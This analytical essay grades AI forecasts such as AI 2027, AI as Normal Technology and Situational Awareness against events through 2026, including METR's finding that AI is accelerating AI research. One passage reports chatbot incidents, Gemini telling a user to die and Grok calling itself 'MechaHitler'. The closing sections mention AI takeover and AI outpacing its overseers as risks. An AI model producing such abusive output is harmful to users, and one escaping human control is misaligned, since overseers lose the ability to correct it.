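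In July 2025 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They found none, and in November the two teams and Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be normal if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but wouldn't be surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

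The two sides also agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both think AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures and let outsiders audit them. Both also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only one side expects an explosion.

If both teams expected daily life in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, slow economic change before then is weak evidence for either view over the other. For example, someone might give each view a 50% chance and think a quiet 2026 was 95% likely on the normal-technology view and 85% likely on the other. After a quiet 2026, they should raise the normal-technology view only to about 53%. AI's contribution to AI research is a better test, because the two teams disagree about where it leads.

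### The record so far

Both sides cite figures on adoption, and the figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Who | Sign of fast adoption | Sign of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 | 40% used generative AI | They used it for 0.5–3.5% of working hours |
| Doctors | 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, in one study | 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023 |
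| ChatGPT users | 100 million within two months | Under 1% used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after release |
| Programmers | 62% used AI to help write code, in one survey | Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that counting users exaggerates AI's effects. But some obstacles to using AI are in the product itself, and a single update can largely remove them quickly. For example, use of "thinking" models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the right model automatically.

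The study behind the 2024 figure for working hours estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At the same rate of saving, using AI for 30% of working hours would raise productivity by 7.5%. The small gain in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about later years, since it mostly reflects how seldom people used AI.

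In May 2026 the wider economy still looked normal. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the dangers of AI, accepted their view of the labour market. In November, Vinsel told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

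Spending on AI suggests rapid adoption. The AI Futures Project points out that spending by users has grown at a historic pace, and that the US Defense Department signed AI contracts worth $800 million in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. Revenue is better evidence of adoption than the number of users, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Cloud companies' spending on data centres is weaker evidence, since it reflects what they expect to sell.

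Software engineering is the most advanced case. If coding takes a third of an engineer's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole job gets only 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would make it 1.5 times faster. Narayanan uses this to explain why companies still employ so many engineers. The limit holds only while AI can't help much with the rest of the work, such as planning and testing the software.

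Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always manage the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. A company can safely automate work with the first kind of agent but not the second.

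The evidence on AI research is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies, and METR estimated in November 2026 that one measure of progress in training AI had sped up sharply that year. In August, however, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", an essay based on two case studies (listed in *At a glance*).

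In his July talk, Narayanan argued that AI was much better at tasks with answers that a computer can check than at creative ones. He thought it was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow fields. Four months later, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so this partly fits Narayanan's distinction, but the result counts heavily against his low opinion of AI's creativity. The joint statement also looks too cautious, since both teams had expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029.

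Narayanan still considers the normal-technology view correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He thinks an AI company could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory, and that this might make AI much faster and more efficient without suddenly putting people out of work. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects much faster change. He thinks a new class of technology could arrive within two years and bring greater change than anyone alive has experienced. If an AI starts to build better successors by itself, *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence would follow quickly, while Narayanan would expect employers to spend decades working out how to use it.

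## How the forecasts have scored

By late 2026, several well-known forecasts about AI were old enough to grade. Grading is easiest when forecasters gave probabilities, as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, while its superforecasters, who have proven records, gave a median of 0.38%. The 169 participants also answered shorter-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 that resolved by mid-2025.

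Three of these questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and the models did much better than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the models' actual results. Because those results happened, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and 1. The superforecasters had given the mathematics result a probability of 0.093, so their score on that question is (0.093 − 1)² ≈ 0.82.

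| Test | Experts' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.77 |

Lower scores are better, and both groups did worse on these three questions than someone would have by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all three wrong, so this is closer to one mistake than to three. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, so their records give little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38% as the chance of extinction.

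*AI 2027* doesn't assign a probability to each event, so nobody can calculate its Brier score. Treating every sentence as a 100% prediction would be unfair, because a forecaster who thinks each detail is 60% likely expects four in ten to be wrong, and each of those would get the worst possible score.

### The pace of progress

The AI Futures Project scores *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real events with their speed in the story. If AI takes 12 months to reach a level that it reached in nine months in the story, the "pace of progress" is 9/12, or 75%. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

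| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon, against a typical path in the authors' simulation | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 |
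| The same, against the graph they published | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.66 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points forecast. The two results for time horizons differ because the published graph contained an error. The simulation is the better test of the model behind the forecast, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the prediction that readers saw.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If those seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight, in four categories, had a pace of 50%, the average of the 15 predictions would be 73%, but the average of the five categories would be only 60%. The authors averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a higher score, with a mean of 75%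 and a median of 84%. They sensibly preferred categories because they think AI's abilities are a better measure of its progress than its computing power.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues revised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The estimate rose partly because progress was faster and partly because the group had changed which predictions it scored. It had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a SWE-bench prediction that had proved wrong, and its predictions about computing power for late 2025.

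The lowest score was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In February its pace was only 17% of what was predicted. The forecasters had decided that AI was less helpful in early 2025 than they originally thought, so uplift started from a lower point, and the 17% doesn't mean it grew at that fraction of the expected rate. They describe the lower starting point as a real way in which events are behind schedule, but one that a measure of pace doesn't capture well.

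By August, the project's biggest forecasting error was about how much the public would care about AI. Its chosen survey showed no increase, though the authors suspect it was a poor measure. The story also has the Chinese government bring the country's AI companies together in mid-2026 and make acquiring computing power a high priority, and neither seemed to have happened. But the gap between Chinese and American models was about four months on one index, reasonably close to the six months in the story.

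Multiplying a timetable by one number assumes that the rest of the scenario will run at the same relative speed. At 65% of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends up to early 2027, and then predicts that AI will take over the research and progress will accelerate sharply. A good score on the trends is weak evidence that the acceleration will follow.

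### Grading the prose

The writers of *AI 2027* judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these were easy. The writers acknowledge that companies were already training AI to follow a written specification when the scenario came out, so that prediction shouldn't count as a successful forecast.

Other sentences leave too much to the grader's judgment. The story says that by late 2025, chatbots in ordinary use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24, when, for example, Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users encourage, but users were only partly responsible for Grok's, so the authors couldn't say whether the prediction had failed. They also judged that the top American AI company led by at most two months, while the story gave it a lead of three to nine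 months. A reader pointed out that they hadn't named the leading company.

Graders outside the group reached different conclusions. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (July 2025) found that AI agents were behind schedule about 13% of the way through the scenario's timeline to self-improving AI. *Checking in on AI-2027* (autumn 2025) called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated", with progress only about a month behind.

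The two verdicts differ less than they seem to. *AI 2027* appeared in early April, so its predictions for August looked about five months ahead. If they came true by the end of September, they took about six months, which is 5/6, or 83%, of the predicted pace. At that pace, a ten-year forecast would come true two years late. *Checking in on AI-2027* concedes that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

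### Dates that moved both ways

When Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 in late 2025, several newspapers exaggerated the change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers compared the old modal year with a new median. The dates moved earlier again during 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
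|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last change in the table is larger than it looks because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lose all its human software engineers. With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

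Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April revision mostly to new measurements. METR had improved its set of tasks, newly tested models continued the faster trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

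The biggest change followed an investigation by METR. From August to October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself.

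*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

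Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

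Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, also found it alarming. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so AI must speed up their own work by much more than it speeds up overall progress. Cotra roughly estimates a factor of ten, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

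Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts those reports. If AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked about giving up its newest AI for an older model, not about working without AI, so 1.3 probably understates AI's total effect.

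Tadepalli has two stronger objections. First, METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Second, METR's finding is about automating AI research, and nothing it measured tests whether AI can learn other kinds of work. People who expect slow change often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but think that AI will then struggle to learn other work for lack of data.

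Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change of mind came late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in November that AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months, yet Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

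### Responsive, or too easy to adjust?

Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, since a forecaster who never changes a date is ignoring evidence. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than a steady drift, because a forecaster who knows that the next revision will probably be towards an earlier date should make some of that revision now.

The April revision nevertheless shows how much the model leaves to judgement. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of Kokotajlo's total change. Nobody has measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs, so he could have defended either figure, however impressive Opus 4.6 may have been.

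Some of the forecasts are also so wide that almost any outcome would fit them. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Moving the median by two years hardly matters within a range that wide. Kokotajlo's range was narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so events could prove him badly wrong within four years.

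The 4% figure is different because it was a prediction by the model that could clearly fail within three months. If METR is right, it did fail. Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up very unexpected and looked for the model's mistake, but reached no firm conclusion. They deserve credit for having a model that could be wrong in this way and for acknowledging its apparent failure.

The group's next step is harder to defend. One of its new forecasts keeps the old model but uses only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But such futures were very rare in the model's simulations. If reality resembles them, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and its predictions of what happens next may be wrong too. If METR's estimate is too high, the group has selected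 the wrong futures.

Besides using this method, Lifland and colleagues extended several trends directly, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These results are only partly independent, because several use Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions. The evidence justifies moving the dates earlier, but a single estimate with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a weak basis for confidence in a particular year.

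### Earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021. In it, more than a year before ChatGPT, he described the rise of chatbots, training runs that cost over $100 million and broad American controls on AI chip exports. His political forecasts were less accurate. He expected AI-written propaganda to become a powerful force, and later acknowledged that it had been less effective than he feared.

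Kokotajlo has called *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 scenario, in which he extended existing trends in AI and considered how society would react. *AI 2027* does the same for about the first two years of its timeline, then describes an intelligence explosion, for which there is no trend to extend. His success with the 2021 scenario is therefore better evidence about the opening of *AI 2027* than about its endings.

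Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, had a mixed record after two years. Investment in AI grew even faster than he expected, and AI became as good at many kinds of office work as he had predicted. His clearest miss was about open models, which anyone can download. He thought they would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret, but in mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The most advanced models did stay private, but such a short lead is not the lasting advantage he wanted secrecy to give the United States.

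Leopold Aschenbrenner's most important predictions in "Situational Awareness" were still unresolved. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the American government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A score based only on the claims that have come due will mostly reflect the essay's less dramatic predictions.

### Did almost everyone expect too little?

In October, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which he had joined in August 2025.

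| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
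| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If it did happen, his forecast would have a Brier score of 0.86.

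According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd considers company leaders "only a little" too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took between six and 18. That judgment is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as six. If a forecast of superintelligence in three years were off by the same ratio, superintelligence would take nine years.

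Todd also places *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. His assessment of its overall pace isn't independent, because it relies on the authors' own figure of 70–90%, but he also compares its revenue figures with what happened. In the story, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

The conclusion that people expected too little holds mainly for AI's abilities and sales. Todd agrees that forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026 were right. Forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey from that year. The AI Futures Project notes that the survey's participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and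 the best models got 81%. But the participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

Todd attributes his errors partly to the fact that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often assumed a rate between the earlier one and the faster one. The faster progress continued, so many of the forecasts were too low. Because these errors share a cause, they don't count as dozens of separate demonstrations that sceptics are always wrong. The next change in the trend could make the same people too optimistic.

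### What a hit can show

*What 2026 Looks Like*, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* were all more accurate about computing power, investment or revenue than about how governments and the public would react. This is a small sample, but the pattern matters because the scenarios' most serious claims depend on those reactions. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee's vote determines whether people survive.

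Accurate revenue forecasts are also weak evidence about whether AI will take over. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 20%. She thinks revenue as high as that of 2026 had a 40% chance if AI is heading for a takeover and a 35% chance if people will stay in control, since a safe and useful AI would sell well too. The high revenue should then raise her estimate only to about 22%. Test scores are similarly weak evidence. They can show that powerful AI is coming sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe, but not what goals it will have or whether people will be able to stop it.

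Another reason for caution about forecasters who become famous for a success is that they may have been lucky. Suppose 200 people write scenarios. Ten are skilled and have a 50% chance of a striking success, while the other 190 have a 5% chance through luck. On average, five skilled writers and between nine and ten lucky ones will succeed. A writer who becomes known this way has about a one in three chance of being skilled, compared with one in twenty for a writer picked at random.

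Forecasts that people make once they are already known as forecasters are a better test, because nobody selected those forecasts for having come true. *AI 2027* is that kind of test for Kokotajlo. Its pace of roughly 75%, over a period when most forecasters underestimated progress, is better evidence of his skill at predicting AI capabilities than *What 2026 Looks Like* was. But the record covers less than two years, and it doesn't yet include the part of the scenario in which AI is more capable than the people trying to control it.
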